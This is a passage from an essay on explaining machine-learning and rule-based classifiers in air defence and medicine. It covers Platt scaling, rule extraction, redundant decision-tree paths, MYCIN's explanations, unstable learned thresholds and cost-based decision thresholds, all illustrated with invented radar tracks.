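The first machine's score of 3 measures distance from the boundary. The disputed track is 15 m/s from it, three times as far as the nearest training tracks, which are 5 m/s away. It doesn't follow that the track is three times as likely to be a missile, or that it has any particular probability of being one. The Gaussian machine's score of 1.18 is also proportional to a distance, but in the space that nobody can picture.

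Platt (1999) proposed a way to get probabilities, now known as Platt scaling. After training the machine, the engineer converts the score f with the same logistic function that gave the two-unit network its output, but with two adjustable numbers:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

A and B are fitted to cases with known labels. If A is −1 and B is 0, a score of 3 becomes a probability of 0.95. If A is −0.5 and B is still 0, it becomes 0.82. The six toy tracks are not enough to choose between these values because the machine separates them perfectly, so a plain fit would keep making the curve steeper and push the disputed track's probability towards 1. A useful fit needs many more tracks, including some that the machine gets wrong, and the resulting probabilities depend on how many of those tracks were missiles.

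Platt considered training a kernel machine to produce probabilities directly, but objected that it would no longer be sparse, meaning that far more of the training cases would stay in the formula. Scaling the score to a probability after training avoids this.

A probability is more useful to a commander than a distance, because engineers can check its calibration on known tracks. But Platt scaling explains no more than the score does, since any two tracks with the same score get the same probability, regardless of what produced that score.

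### Rules that imitate the machine

Some researchers have tried to replace the formula with rules that people can read. One simple method is to relabel the training data with the machine's own outputs and train a decision tree on the new labels. Since the machine can label any input, engineers can also generate extra training cases. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes a method that generates these cases close to the support vectors, where the boundary needs the most detail.

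Martens and colleagues define *fidelity* as the percentage of test cases on which the rules and the machine agree. For the Gaussian toy machine, the rule "missile if the speed is between 245 and 335 m/s" would have a fidelity of nearly 100%. Martens and colleagues want extracted rules to agree with what experts already know, for instance that a higher income should not make a loan applicant riskier. The toy rule would make the strange upper limit obvious, and an air-defence officer who read it would surely ask why an object at 400 m/s is an aircraft when one at 310 m/s is a missile.

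*Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines*, an earlier comparison by members of the same group, reports that the rules "lose only a small percentage in performance". But its test problems included measurements of iris flowers, medical diagnosis and credit applications, which are much simpler than radar images. In 2008 Martens and colleagues knew of no extraction method that worked well with large numbers of inputs, the condition under which support-vector machines are strongest.

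They also found drawbacks in individual methods. One method draws boxes around clusters of cases, using support vectors as corners. The boxes can overlap or leave gaps, so a new case may get conflicting answers or none, and every rule includes every input. Another method works only for straight boundaries. Twelve years later, *White-box Induction From SVM Models* (2020) still criticised existing methods for ignoring the machine's internal workings, working only for certain kernels or giving results too complex to interpret, though it was promoting its own alternative.

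A set of rules also has to be small to be readable. Martens and colleagues report an experiment in which people answered questions about models shown as tables, trees or written rules. Tables worked best, but in every format people gave far fewer correct answers about the larger models.

Relabelling also hides the machine's errors from an investigator. Martens and colleagues recommend it partly because it removes noise from the data. In their example the machine was 90% accurate, so relabelling changed about one label in ten. In a military dataset, those would be the cases where the machine had misclassified an aircraft as a missile or the reverse, and an investigator would want to see them first.

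### Colour charts

Van Belle and colleagues leave the machine as it is and try to split its score into parts that each depend on one input or a pair of inputs. A chart called a nomogram shows each part as a coloured bar or square. The reader finds the colour for each value, converts it into points and adds up the points. The nomogram is exact for linear kernels and for polynomial kernels of degree two, but for a Gaussian kernel it leaves out part of the score.

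The chart can leave out much of the machine's calculation. In one artificial problem, the two groups lay on two circles, one inside the other, and a third input was irrelevant. The machine classified every case correctly, but the chart agreed with it on only 41% of the training cases, less than the 50% expected from a coin toss. On a checkerboard pattern, they agreed on 56%. Agreement was much higher on real data, at 98% for the iris flowers and 100% for a set of diabetes records.

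For the circles, a wider kernel solved the problem. The new machine was just as accurate, and the chart matched it closely. Van Belle and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the settings that are easier to explain when several perform equally well, which seems sensible. But they found no good settings for a spiral pattern, which needs a narrow kernel, or for the checkerboard, although a different kernel raised the agreement on the checkerboard to 99%.

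Even an accurate chart can mislead someone who reads one bar at a time. In a model of German loan applications, the bar for loan length showed that longer loans lowered an applicant's score, but extending one applicant's loan from 35 to 50 months raised it. The extension lowered the score by 0.84 points on that bar, but added 0.73 and 0.89 points in the squares that combined loan length with bank balance and with loan size.

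The number of squares is also a problem. Seven inputs form 21 pairs, but a radar image with 16,384 brightness values forms about 134 million. Van Belle and colleagues admit that the method is hard to use with even a moderate number of inputs.

### Use on radar images

Early tests on radar images nevertheless went well. *Support vector machines and target classification* (Karlsen, Gorsich and Gerhart, 2000) tested the method on military vehicles and radar data. It matched or beat the standard neural networks of the time and had fewer settings to adjust. In the same year, Zhao, Principe and colleagues compared it with two other learning methods on the MSTAR images. Their classifiers beat template matching, which compares each image with stored reference images, and were better at rejecting "confusers", vehicles that the system is not supposed to recognise.

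A Gaussian kernel confines each known group to a limited region, which is why it failed on the object at 400 m/s. The same property can help with confusers if the system can output "unknown", because an unfamiliar vehicle may fall outside every region. The toy machine, however, can only output "missile" or "aircraft".

Published research on recognising vehicles in radar images has since moved mostly to neural networks.

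## Is a decision tree or a chain of rules its own explanation?

Each step of a decision tree is a test that anyone can understand, such as whether an object is fast, and a computer can print the tests that led to an output. Many researchers therefore regard the printed path as the explanation. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports that people have called trees interpretable on these grounds for at least two decades, and that this view supports recent proposals to use them for high-risk decisions. The builders of early rule systems had the same idea. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) states that if the rules show well enough why a program acted, explaining the action can simply mean printing them.

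Certification work also tends to rate whole families of model. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) examines what it would take to approve learned models for aircraft, trains and cars. Its contributors included engineers from Airbus, Thales and the French defence procurement agency. The paper's table of methods describes linear models as "easily interpretable" and includes support-vector machines among them. That description fits the 245 m/s machine but not the one with a Gaussian kernel. For trees, the table lists speed as an advantage, and instability and trouble with missing data as drawbacks. Instability also affects explanations, because a few extra training cases can produce a different tree, which may print a different reason for the same track.

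A printed path is faithful, because the computer carried out those tests in that order. But it may include tests that made no difference to the output, and it does not include the reasons for using those tests.

### A path with a step too many

The following tree is invented and represents no real system. It first tests whether an object is fast (above 245 m/s). It labels a fast object "threat" if the object is closing (coming nearer) and "no threat" if it is not. It also labels a slow object "threat" if the object is closing. If a slow object is not closing, the label depends on whether it answers the transponder signal. The tree has five paths.

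| Path | Output | Enough to fix the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, closing | Threat | Closing |
| Fast, not closing | No threat | Fast, not closing |
| Slow, closing | Threat | Closing |
| Slow, not closing, silent | Threat | Slow, silent |
| Slow, not closing, replying | No threat | Not closing, replying |

The path for the disputed track is "fast, closing". But the tree also classifies a slow, closing object as a threat, so the speed made no difference. A crew that read the path might spend its one minute checking the speed measurement, although no correction to it could change the output. The shorter reason, "closing", also makes a fault in the tree much easier to see. The tree classifies everything that approaches as a threat, including a slow airliner with a working transponder.

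A *sufficient reason* for a case's output is a set of the case's feature values that guarantees that output whatever the other features are, and that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed. For the disputed track, "closing" is a sufficient reason and "fast" is not. A sufficient reason need not be the smallest one for that case. Izza and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason, but finding the smallest is much harder in general.

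One method is to list, for every path with a different output, the features that keep the case off it. The disputed track stays off "fast, not closing" only because of its course. It stays off "slow, not closing, replying" because of its speed, its course and its silence. A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each list. The course is on both lists, so it is a sufficient reason by itself. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), an earlier paper by the same authors, describes a related test, which drops one feature from a path and checks whether any path to a different output then becomes possible.

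A decision can have more than one sufficient reason. An object that is slow, closing and silent is a threat because it is closing, but being slow and silent would also be enough. If the crew discovered that it was actually flying away, the output would stay the same. Izza and colleagues deliberately leave out reasons that involve features not tested on the path, so their method would report only "closing" here.

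If the tree began with "closing?", the path for the disputed track would have a single test, but other paths would still contain superfluous ones. No ordering of the tests can avoid this. Both short reasons for "threat" can apply to the same object, but each object follows only one path, so the paths can't all match the short reasons. Izza and colleagues prove that the number of superfluous tests on a path can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the right output is "threat" whenever at least one of twenty warning signs is present. Any tree that gets every case right then has a path with twenty tests for an object that shows only the last sign tested, although that sign alone is enough.

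### How often this happens

Izza and colleagues examined 24 trees that textbooks, surveys and other publications had used as examples. Every tree had at least one path with a superfluous feature, and the share of such paths ranged from 11% to 80%. They also trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. In trees from Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce readable trees, an average of 32.1% of paths contained superfluous features. The average was 46.9% in trees from ITI, an older program.

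Other researchers had optimised trees to be as small as possible while staying accurate, but these were no better. Between 55% and 75% of their paths included at least one unnecessary test. In one such tree, for noughts and crosses, a path tested five squares when two were enough.

These figures count paths rather than decisions. Izza and colleagues also report that the affected paths covered 20.1% of all possible inputs for Interpretable AI and 37.7% for ITI. This measure weights rare and common inputs equally, so it doesn't show how often a user would receive an overlong reason. Results also varied widely between trees. None of the 61 paths in Interpretable AI's tree for handwritten digits had a superfluous feature, but 86% of the paths in its tree for rating cars did.

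The authors conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) goes further and calls the existence of interpretable models a misconception. This seems too strong, because even a path with unnecessary tests guarantees the output, and anyone can follow it. Removing the unnecessary tests from an Interpretable AI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, while the same kind of calculation is hard for many other types of model. A better conclusion is that a tree needs a further tool to show which of its steps mattered, and that this tool is fast and exact.

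The calculation also depends on which inputs count as possible. An object hovering over one spot can't be closing, but a program that treats speed and course as independent will count that combination as possible. Marques-Silva describes research on excluding impossible inputs, which can make sufficient reasons shorter.

### Deep trees and forests

A long path may test the same feature several times. For instance, it might require a speed above 200 m/s, then below 300, and later above 245. The speed must then be between 245 and 300, but no single test gives that range. Izza and colleagues found an example in a published tree for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. One path tested the number of previous offences more than once, and together the tests allowed only the value 2. The path also tested for juvenile crimes, which made no difference. The tests could be reduced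 to whether the person had exactly two previous offences and was no older than 25.

Some trees are too deep to read. One that ITI trained on thyroid data had 222 nodes and was 93% accurate. A path through it had 40 tests, but five or six features were enough to determine the output. Part of this difference is probably due to the path testing some features more than once. A doctor who received the path would have to go through all 40 conditions to find the few that mattered.

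Engineers often combine many trees in a random forest, which gives the output that most of its trees vote for. A single path in a forest may list too few features to explain the output, rather than too many. In an invented forest of three trees, each with one test, one tree votes "threat" if the object is fast, another if it is closing and the third if it is silent. The disputed track is fast, closing and silent, so it gets all three votes. Any two of these features guarantee that output, but no single feature does. Each of the three pairs is therefore a sufficient reason for the output, and none of them appears on any path because each path lists only one feature.

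For a forest of 500 trees with 15 tests on each path, printing the paths for one track would list 7,500 tests. Marques-Silva reports that researchers can compute sufficient reasons for forests faster than some approximate methods can produce explanations. But this requires specialised logic software, so a forest is hardly its own explanation.

### What WHY and HOW could answer

The people who write a rule system presumably have reasons for their rules. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. It is a well-documented attempt to use the rules themselves as explanations. The US Navy paid for some of the later research on MYCIN's explanations, including Clancey's *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (1981).

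MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could conclude an identity and turned each unknown condition in those rules into a new goal. It prompted the doctor for facts it needed from them. It recorded every goal, the rules it had tried and the condition that caused any rule to fail.

Scott and colleagues give an example in which MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. It listed three conditions as already established, including that the organism was facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the infection also came from outside the hospital, the rule gave strong evidence for a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY showed the next goal up, which was to identify the organism. HOW worked in the opposite direction. When the doctor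 asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, it named another rule. When asked about the result of a laboratory stain, it answered that the doctor had supplied it.

These answers are faithful, and they would suit an operator who wants to know what a system is doing. But MYCIN's WHY command only explained what the program would use a fact for. A doctor could not use it to find out why the rule was medically sound, because MYCIN didn't contain that information.

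### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey ran into this limit when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. The rule includes neither this chemistry nor people's judgement that the discolouration is undesirable, so a trace would show only that the patient was 6 and that the rule had therefore excluded the drug.

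Nobody can tell when to break a rule without knowing the grounds for it. If tetracycline were the only drug that could save a child's life, a doctor who knew the rule was there to protect teeth would probably prescribe it. Knowing the grounds also helps readers find mistakes. Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, gives the age limit as 7 instead of 8. To tell which number is right, a reader needs to know the mechanism and look up when the permanent teeth finish forming.

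Clancey distinguishes rules that rest on definitions, identifying properties or common facts about the world from rules that rest on causes. Naming the definition, property or fact is usually enough to support the first kinds, while a causal rule needs an account of the process that connects its conditions to its conclusion. In air defence, the rule that a valid coded reply indicates a friendly aircraft rests on an identifying property. But the rule that a fast, silent object descending towards a radar is a missile depends on how missiles attack radars, and on whether friendly aircraft ever descend in the same way.

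The people who wrote the rules may not be able to justify them. Clancey found that doctors very often couldn't explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. An explanation also has no natural stopping point, since each step can be broken down further until it reaches chemical bonding. People tend to be satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, but familiarity is a poor test of truth. Medical students learned to associate low sugar in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the sugar. Research has since discredited this explanation, although it remains a good way to remember the sign.

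### Keeping the grounds with the rules

William Swartout's XPLAIN, described in 1983, wrote programs automatically and recorded the reasons for each part as it did so. Its test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. Swartout supplied facts about causes and effects, along with general principles such as lowering the dose when a finding makes the drug more dangerous, and XPLAIN built the program from them. If a doctor wanted to know why the program requested a blood calcium level, XPLAIN could trace the request to the fact that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart prone to a dangerous rhythm.

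This comes much closer to a justification than MYCIN's WHY, but XPLAIN could only repeat what its builders had entered. A false medical fact would have produced a wrong rule and an equally coherent explanation of it. Clancey originally thought such grounds objectively documented why a rule was correct. In his 1993 notes, he instead calls them design rationales, which help later readers understand why someone wrote a rule and improve it but don't prove it right. Such a rationale would still be useful in a weapon system. A note that Patriot's missile criteria covered weapons from all over the world would have given officers preparing for Iraq a reason to question them.

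Designers could put the grounds into the rules by writing a separate rule for each step of the causal process. Clancey considered this but saw it as impractical where doctors can't observe the steps, as is the case for many of them. Doctors often infer how an organism entered the body from the diagnosis, so they can't use the route of entry to reach the diagnosis. Air defence has a similar problem with a pilot's intention, which would explain why an aircraft is descending towards a ship. The ship's crew can observe only the descent.

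Clancey left the rules as they were and added explanations to them. He wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation of a rule about alcoholism was that the condition weakens the patient's defences and lets organisms from the mouth reach the lungs, but the reader had to know the remaining steps.

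### Order and exceptions in long chains

The US Navy threat-rating algorithm that Liebhaber and Feher reported shows that even a short chain of rules can depend on its order. If the algorithm starts with the wrong type of aircraft, the rating can be useless even when every comparison with that type is correct. A speed of 260 m/s is normal for a fighter but very unusual for a helicopter. An officer who reads only the list of cues could easily miss that they all depend on the earlier choice of aircraft type.

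In MYCIN, Clancey found that the order of conditions inside a rule often followed a plan. For example, the program established that a patient had meningitis before it considered whether bacteria were the cause. This order is sensible, but the rules did not include the reason for it, so MYCIN could not explain it. The order of the rules themselves followed no plan, since MYCIN tried them by number and they were numbered in the order they had been entered.

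MYCIN tried all the rules relevant to a goal, so their order mainly affected which question it asked first. In a system that stops at the first matching rule, the order can determine the output. Suppose a ship's system has one rule that a fast, silent object is a missile and another that an object on a friendly return route is an aircraft. If the disputed track is on such a route, it matches both rules, and the system applies whichever comes first. A trace that lists only the rules used would not mention the other rule.

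A trace also lists exceptions in the same way as evidence. The conclusion of a *default rule* holds unless a known exception applies. Clancey found many exceptions in MYCIN's rules, usually written as negative conditions. One rule suggested a certain bacterium if the patient had a particular rash and did not have leukaemia. The rash was the evidence, and the rule excluded leukaemia only because leukaemia could have caused the rash.

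An invented naval equivalent is the rule that a silent object is hostile unless someone has reported a transponder failure. The trace for the disputed track would contain the line "no failure reported". This line is true if the transponder works, but also if it has failed and nobody knows, which is probably what happened to the Tornado, or if the report is stuck in a broken communications link. A conclusion reached by default can also change when new information arrives, even if none of the earlier facts was wrong. A sufficient reason for such a conclusion has to include the absence of every exception, so a rule with twenty exceptions needs at least twenty lines like "no failure reported".

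### Uncertainty at every step

MYCIN gave each conclusion a certainty factor of up to 1, which meant complete certainty. It calculated this factor by multiplying the certainty of the rule by that of the rule's least certain condition. In the hospital example, the program had listed "facultative" among the established facts, but its answer to HOW showed a certainty of only 0.8, with 0.2 for the alternative that the organism lives without oxygen. The next rule had a factor of 0.8 and the one after it 0.9. If all the other conditions were certain, the identity at the end of the chain would have a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.58. A doctor who saw only the list of established facts would not have expected such a low figure.

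When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties a and b, MYCIN combined them as a + b(1 − a). This can count the same evidence twice. Suppose, in another invented example, that one rule gives "hostile" a certainty of 0.6 because an object is silent, and another does the same because the object's identity is unknown. If the identity is unknown only because the object is silent, there is only one piece of evidence, and the combined certainty of 0.84 is too high even though each line of the trace is correct by itself. It should have stayed near 0.6.

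Clancey points out that the factors in MYCIN's causal rules also combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider that cause when choosing a treatment. A military rule with a factor of 0.6 for "hostile" could likewise mean that most such objects are hostile, or that few are but missing one would be a disaster. A commander would need to know which, but couldn't tell from the number.

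Small errors also add up in a long chain. If a chain has 300 steps, all of them needed, and each is independently right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 5% of the time. Real chains often do better because some steps are superfluous or support each other, but this is hard to judge from a 300-line printout.

### Checking a trace line by line

Defenders of rule systems can reply that an investigator can at least check a flawed trace one line at a time. A MYCIN consultation that Clancey reproduces shows why this helps. The program asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection, and the doctor answered no. One rule concluded with complete certainty that the patient's immune system was not suppressed, and another then concluded with equal certainty that the patient had not received corticosteroids, drugs that weaken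 the immune system. MYCIN therefore skipped a rule about infections in patients who take them.

A doctor could easily answer no to the general question without thinking of a recent prescription. The trace shows where MYCIN used that answer and lists both rules. An investigator could compare the conclusion with the patient's drug chart, and an engineer could change the rule so that the program asks about steroids directly. In a neural network, the same mistake might be spread over thousands of weights, with no single rule to correct.

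The reply works well for investigators and engineers, who have time. At 30 seconds a line, checking a 300-line trace takes two and a half hours. The reader also has to compare several rules, since only that reveals double-counted evidence or a badly chosen order. To decide whether a rule is sound, the investigator still needs its grounds from another source.

MYCIN also records the rules that failed, so an investigator can find out why a rule that would have led to a different answer did not apply. For the disputed track, this might be a rule that recognises returning friendly aircraft by their route. But if nobody wrote a rule for a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, the trace will not show that the rule is missing.

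## What justifies a threshold learned from data?

The 245 m/s threshold in the speed rule needs justification as much as the age limit in MYCIN's tetracycline rule does, but a program, not an expert, chose it using six tracks.

A number like this, at which a tree or rule divides a feature, is a *split threshold*. A *decision threshold* is the score above which a model's output counts as an alarm or a target. For the two-unit network it was 0.5, and any higher output meant "threat". Data can partly justify a split threshold. A decision threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and radar tracks don't contain that information.

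### How a program arrives at 245

A typical tree-learning program sorts the training cases by a feature, tries the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring values as a threshold, and keeps the one that separates the classes best. For the six invented speeds, it would try five midpoints.

A common way to score a threshold uses *entropy*, which measures in bits how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group are missiles, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 0 for a group of one kind and 1 for an even mixture, so the six tracks together, half of them missiles, have an entropy of 1. A threshold's score is how much it lowers the entropy, with each side weighted by its number of tracks. At 225 m/s, for example, the two tracks below are both aircraft and have an entropy of 0, while the one aircraft and three missiles above have an entropy of 0.81. The weighted average is 4/6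 × 0.81, or 0.54, so the score is 1 − 0.54, or 0.46.

| Threshold (m/s) | Tracks below | Tracks above | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | 1 aircraft | 2 aircraft, 3 missiles | 0.19 |
| 225 | 2 aircraft | 1 aircraft, 3 missiles | 0.46 |
| 245 | 3 aircraft | 3 missiles | 1.00 |
| 270 | 3 aircraft, 1 missile | 2 missiles | 0.46 |
| 300 | 3 aircraft, 2 missiles | 1 missile | 0.19 |

The program therefore picks 245, as the support-vector machine did, although taking the midpoint of the gap is only a convention.

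Suppose an analyst removes the missile at 250 from the data because its identity is in doubt. The slowest remaining missile flew at 290, so the program sets the threshold at 265, and the disputed track at 260 is now classified as an aircraft. Both thresholds classify every track in their own training data correctly. "Missile, because 260 is above 245" was a faithful explanation of the first output, but that output depended on a single old recording.

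### How much learned thresholds move

Larger training sets make thresholds more stable, though less than one might expect. Geurts and Wehenkel (2000), in *Investigation and Reduction of Discretization Variance in Decision Tree Induction*, drew 100 random samples of each size from a database and let the standard method choose a threshold for the same feature each time. With 50 examples per sample, the thresholds had a standard deviation of 91, compared with 170 for the feature itself. The thresholds' standard deviation fell to 55 with 500 examples and 37 with 2,000. Using 40 times as much data reduced the spread by a factor of 2.5, but would have reduced the spread of an average by a factor of more than six.

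The choice of feature also varied after the first test. Geurts and Wehenkel trained 50 trees on 500 examples each, and all 50 tested the same feature first. Only 27 agreed on the next feature along one branch, and 22 along the other. Tests further down a tree are learned from fewer examples, because every split divides the data. Geurts and Wehenkel conclude that "we can not really trust the choice of attributes and thresholds".

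They also tried to make the thresholds vary less. The most practical method finds the lowest and highest values that score almost as well as the best one, and uses their midpoint. With 500 examples, this cut the standard deviation from 55 to 20. In complete trees trained on 1,000 examples from the same database, however, the error rate only fell from 11.2% to 10.7%, and the trees grew by nearly half. A tree can apparently work about as well with somewhat different thresholds, so a low error rate is poor evidence for any exact value.

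### Equally good models

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error on test cases. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that modellers therefore can't determine which of these models generated the data.

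People who read a decision tree may supply their own justification for a split. Breiman once showed Colorado judges a tree that predicted how long criminal cases took. One split separated out a district with longer delays, and he overheard a judge say he had known the people there were dragging their feet. Breiman tells the story to show how readable trees are, but it also shows how easily readers can mistake a split for confirmation of what they already believed.

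*Predictive multiplicity* means that models with similar accuracy give different outputs for the same case. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure it with a *conflict ratio*, the share of comparable models that disagree with the majority about a case, which can be at most 0.5. A toy version relearns the threshold six times, leaving out a different one of the six tracks each time. Four of the six rules still have a threshold of 245. Leaving out the aircraft at 240 gives 230, and leaving out the missile at 250 gives 265. Five rules classify the disputed track as a missile and one as an aircraft, so its conflict ratio is 1/6. This is not the probability that the object is an aircraft, because all six rules could be wrong about an object at 4 km.

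Frohnapfel and colleagues used an algorithm that lists every sufficiently accurate small tree for a dataset. On US reoffending data, it found over two million trees, and about 52% of people received conflicting predictions. A person counts towards that figure even if only one tree disagrees with the rest. The method also needs a limit on how much worse a model may be than the best one. In two other experiments, the limit was 10 percentage points of accuracy, which seems generous for models meant to be comparable.

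*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from records of released prisoners in Catalonia. Singh and Castillo built 78 scoring models of similar accuracy that gave quite different weights to the same features. Two models chosen at random agreed on 91% of people. The contrast with 52% is smaller than it looks, because at least one of the 78 models disagreed with the others on about 30% of people. Even so, most people's predictions did not depend on the choice of model, and the conflicts were mainly among people whose scores were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped, such as the rule that a sign of rehabilitation could never raise a person's risk score.

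*Data as a Lever* (2025) extends the study of multiplicity to neighbouring datasets, so that those who prepare data can take it into account from the start. Models can also agree on an output but rely on different features, so agreement on the label does not establish the reason for it. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. If one model rejects a loan that an equally accurate model would approve, the applicant can fairly ask why the lender used the first. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) takes up an earlier description of this problem as a "crisis of justifiability".

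Singh and Castillo resolve such conflicts by giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 models. Compared with a single scoring model, this rule reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as risky from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%. They defend it with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. In air defence, the equivalent would be to hold fire whenever any of the comparable models returned "aircraft", as one of the six toy rules does. A commander whose site holds thousands of people might want the opposite policy. The choice depends on which mistake is worse, and that can't be determined from the models.

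### Putting a price on mistakes

Suppose p is the probability that a track is a missile. Firing is a mistake if the track is an aircraft, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of holding fire is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of missing a missile. Firing has the lower expected cost when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which gives the rule:

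act if p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from the principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. Under this principle, the threshold is 0.5 if both mistakes are equally bad, 100/101 (about 0.99) if a false alarm is 100 times worse, and about 0.01 if a miss is 100 times worse. The two-unit network's output for the disputed track was 0.65, which would justify firing if the mistakes are equally bad or a miss is 100 times worse, but not if a false alarm is 100 times worse. This reasoning assumes that 0.65 is a real probability, and there is no evidence that it is.

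The formula leaves out the cost of correct decisions. If an interceptor costs I whatever it hits, the threshold rises to (C_false + I) / (C_false + C_miss). *Advanced Machine Learning*, a set of university slides from LMU, points out that multiplying every cost by the same amount leaves the threshold unchanged. An armed force therefore only has to decide how large the costs are relative to each other, although that is still hard.

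Data can help to estimate how many people would die if a missile got through or if the battery shot down an airliner, but they can't show how a commander should weigh the lives of the battery's own soldiers against those of passengers who have no part in the war. The harm done by an error also differs from case to case, as Elkan and Zadrozny stress in work summarised in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001). A false alarm does far less harm if the object is a friendly drone than if it is an airliner.

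The right threshold also depends on the action that follows. If the crew will only check a second radar, responding to a false alarm takes a few seconds, so a low threshold is reasonable. The same threshold may be much too low for firing. A system that shows the crew only the word "threat", without the score, hides this difference, because someone has already chosen the threshold, perhaps without knowing what the crew would do.

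### When most alarms are false

The probability in the cost rule must also account for the *base rate*, which is how often the event occurs among the cases the system judges. In an invented example, a warning system detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless events, and one event in 100,000 is a real attack.

On average, 100,000 events would produce 0.999 correct alarms from the one attack and about 100 false alarms from the other 99,999 events. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore 0.999 / 100.998, or about 1%. An operator who knew only that the system was "99.9% accurate" might well think that an alarm had a 0.1% chance of being false.

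If a false alarm is 100 times worse than a miss, an alarm has to be right about 99% of the time to justify acting on it. At this base rate and with the same detection rate, the system could raise only about one false alarm per 10 million harmless events, which is 10,000 times fewer than it produces. If a second system with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the probability of a real attack would rise from 1% to about 91%, provided that the two systems made their mistakes independently. Two sensors that the same sunlight can dazzle do not meet this condition. Bläsius and Siekmann (2021), in *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* (AI in military early-warning systems), mention past errors caused by light from the sun or moon and by flocks of birds. They warn that independent sources may not be available to check a report of an attack.

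The base rate is partly a political judgement. If officers think that a crisis has made an attack 100 times as likely, their estimate of the probability that the invented alarm above is real rises from 1% to about 50%. In January 2020, days after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that it took for a cruise missile. Bläsius and Siekmann argue that the crew was expecting an American attack and probably gave the political situation too much weight. They think that a machine might have done better by using facts such as the size of the radar signal, though this is speculation.

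### Probabilities that stop being true

The cost rule works only if the model is well calibrated. For example, about 80% of the tracks with an output of 0.8 should be missiles. Engineers can test this by grouping tracks of known identity by output and counting the missiles in each group. A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell missiles from aircraft. If it returned 0.5 for all six toy tracks, it would be perfectly calibrated, because three of them are missiles.

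High thresholds are hard to test. An output that is right 97% of the time makes only two more mistakes per hundred cases than one that is right 99% of the time, so a reliable test needs hundreds of known cases with outputs in that range. Nuclear early-warning systems have never detected a real attack, so their designers have to estimate the detection rate from tests and simulations.

A model can also lose its calibration when conditions change. Suppose a model learned from a set in which half the tracks were missiles, and it gives a new track an output of 0.8, which means odds of 4 to 1 that the track is a missile. If only one track in 100 is a missile where the battery now operates, the odds become 4 × 1/99, and the probability is about 4%. An engineer who knows the new base rate can make this correction, but it works only if missiles and aircraft still look the same as they did in training.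 If the enemy buys a missile that flies more slowly or at a greater height, the engineer needs new labelled tracks.

Changing the mix of cases in the training data can have the same effect as moving the decision threshold. Elkan proves that changing the proportion of negative examples can make an ordinary training method account for how serious each kind of error is. An engineer who adds many missile tracks, perhaps only because they were easy to simulate, may therefore make the model more likely to classify objects as missiles, even if the threshold stays at 0.5.

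### How bright is "bright"?

Some of the difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. Bläsius and Siekmann distinguish uncertainty from vagueness. The rule that a car's owner is its current user is uncertain, because someone else may be driving. The rule that a heavy car uses a lot of fuel is vague, because no exact weight makes a car heavy, and a number between 0 and 1 may describe the rule's truth better. Whether a sensor signal is bright or large is also a matter of degree. A program that classifies flashes as "bright" or not has to use a threshold, and two flashes that differ by less than the sensor's measurement error can fall on opposite sides of it.

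Any such threshold is partly arbitrary, because there is no exact speed at which "fast" begins. But an object on the radar either is or isn't a missile, so a threshold can be tested against objects whose identities are known. A threshold of 245 m/s does far better on this test than 100 m/s would. On the six tracks, only the choice of a value between 240 and 250 m/s is arbitrary.

Designers can avoid a sharp line by letting the value of "fast" rise gradually from 0 at 240 m/s to 1 at 250 m/s. Geurts and Wehenkel report that tests with gradual transitions can make trees less sensitive to the choice of training data. But someone then has to justify two numbers instead of one, and the crew still needs a sharp line to decide whether to fire.

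### Values that people set by hand

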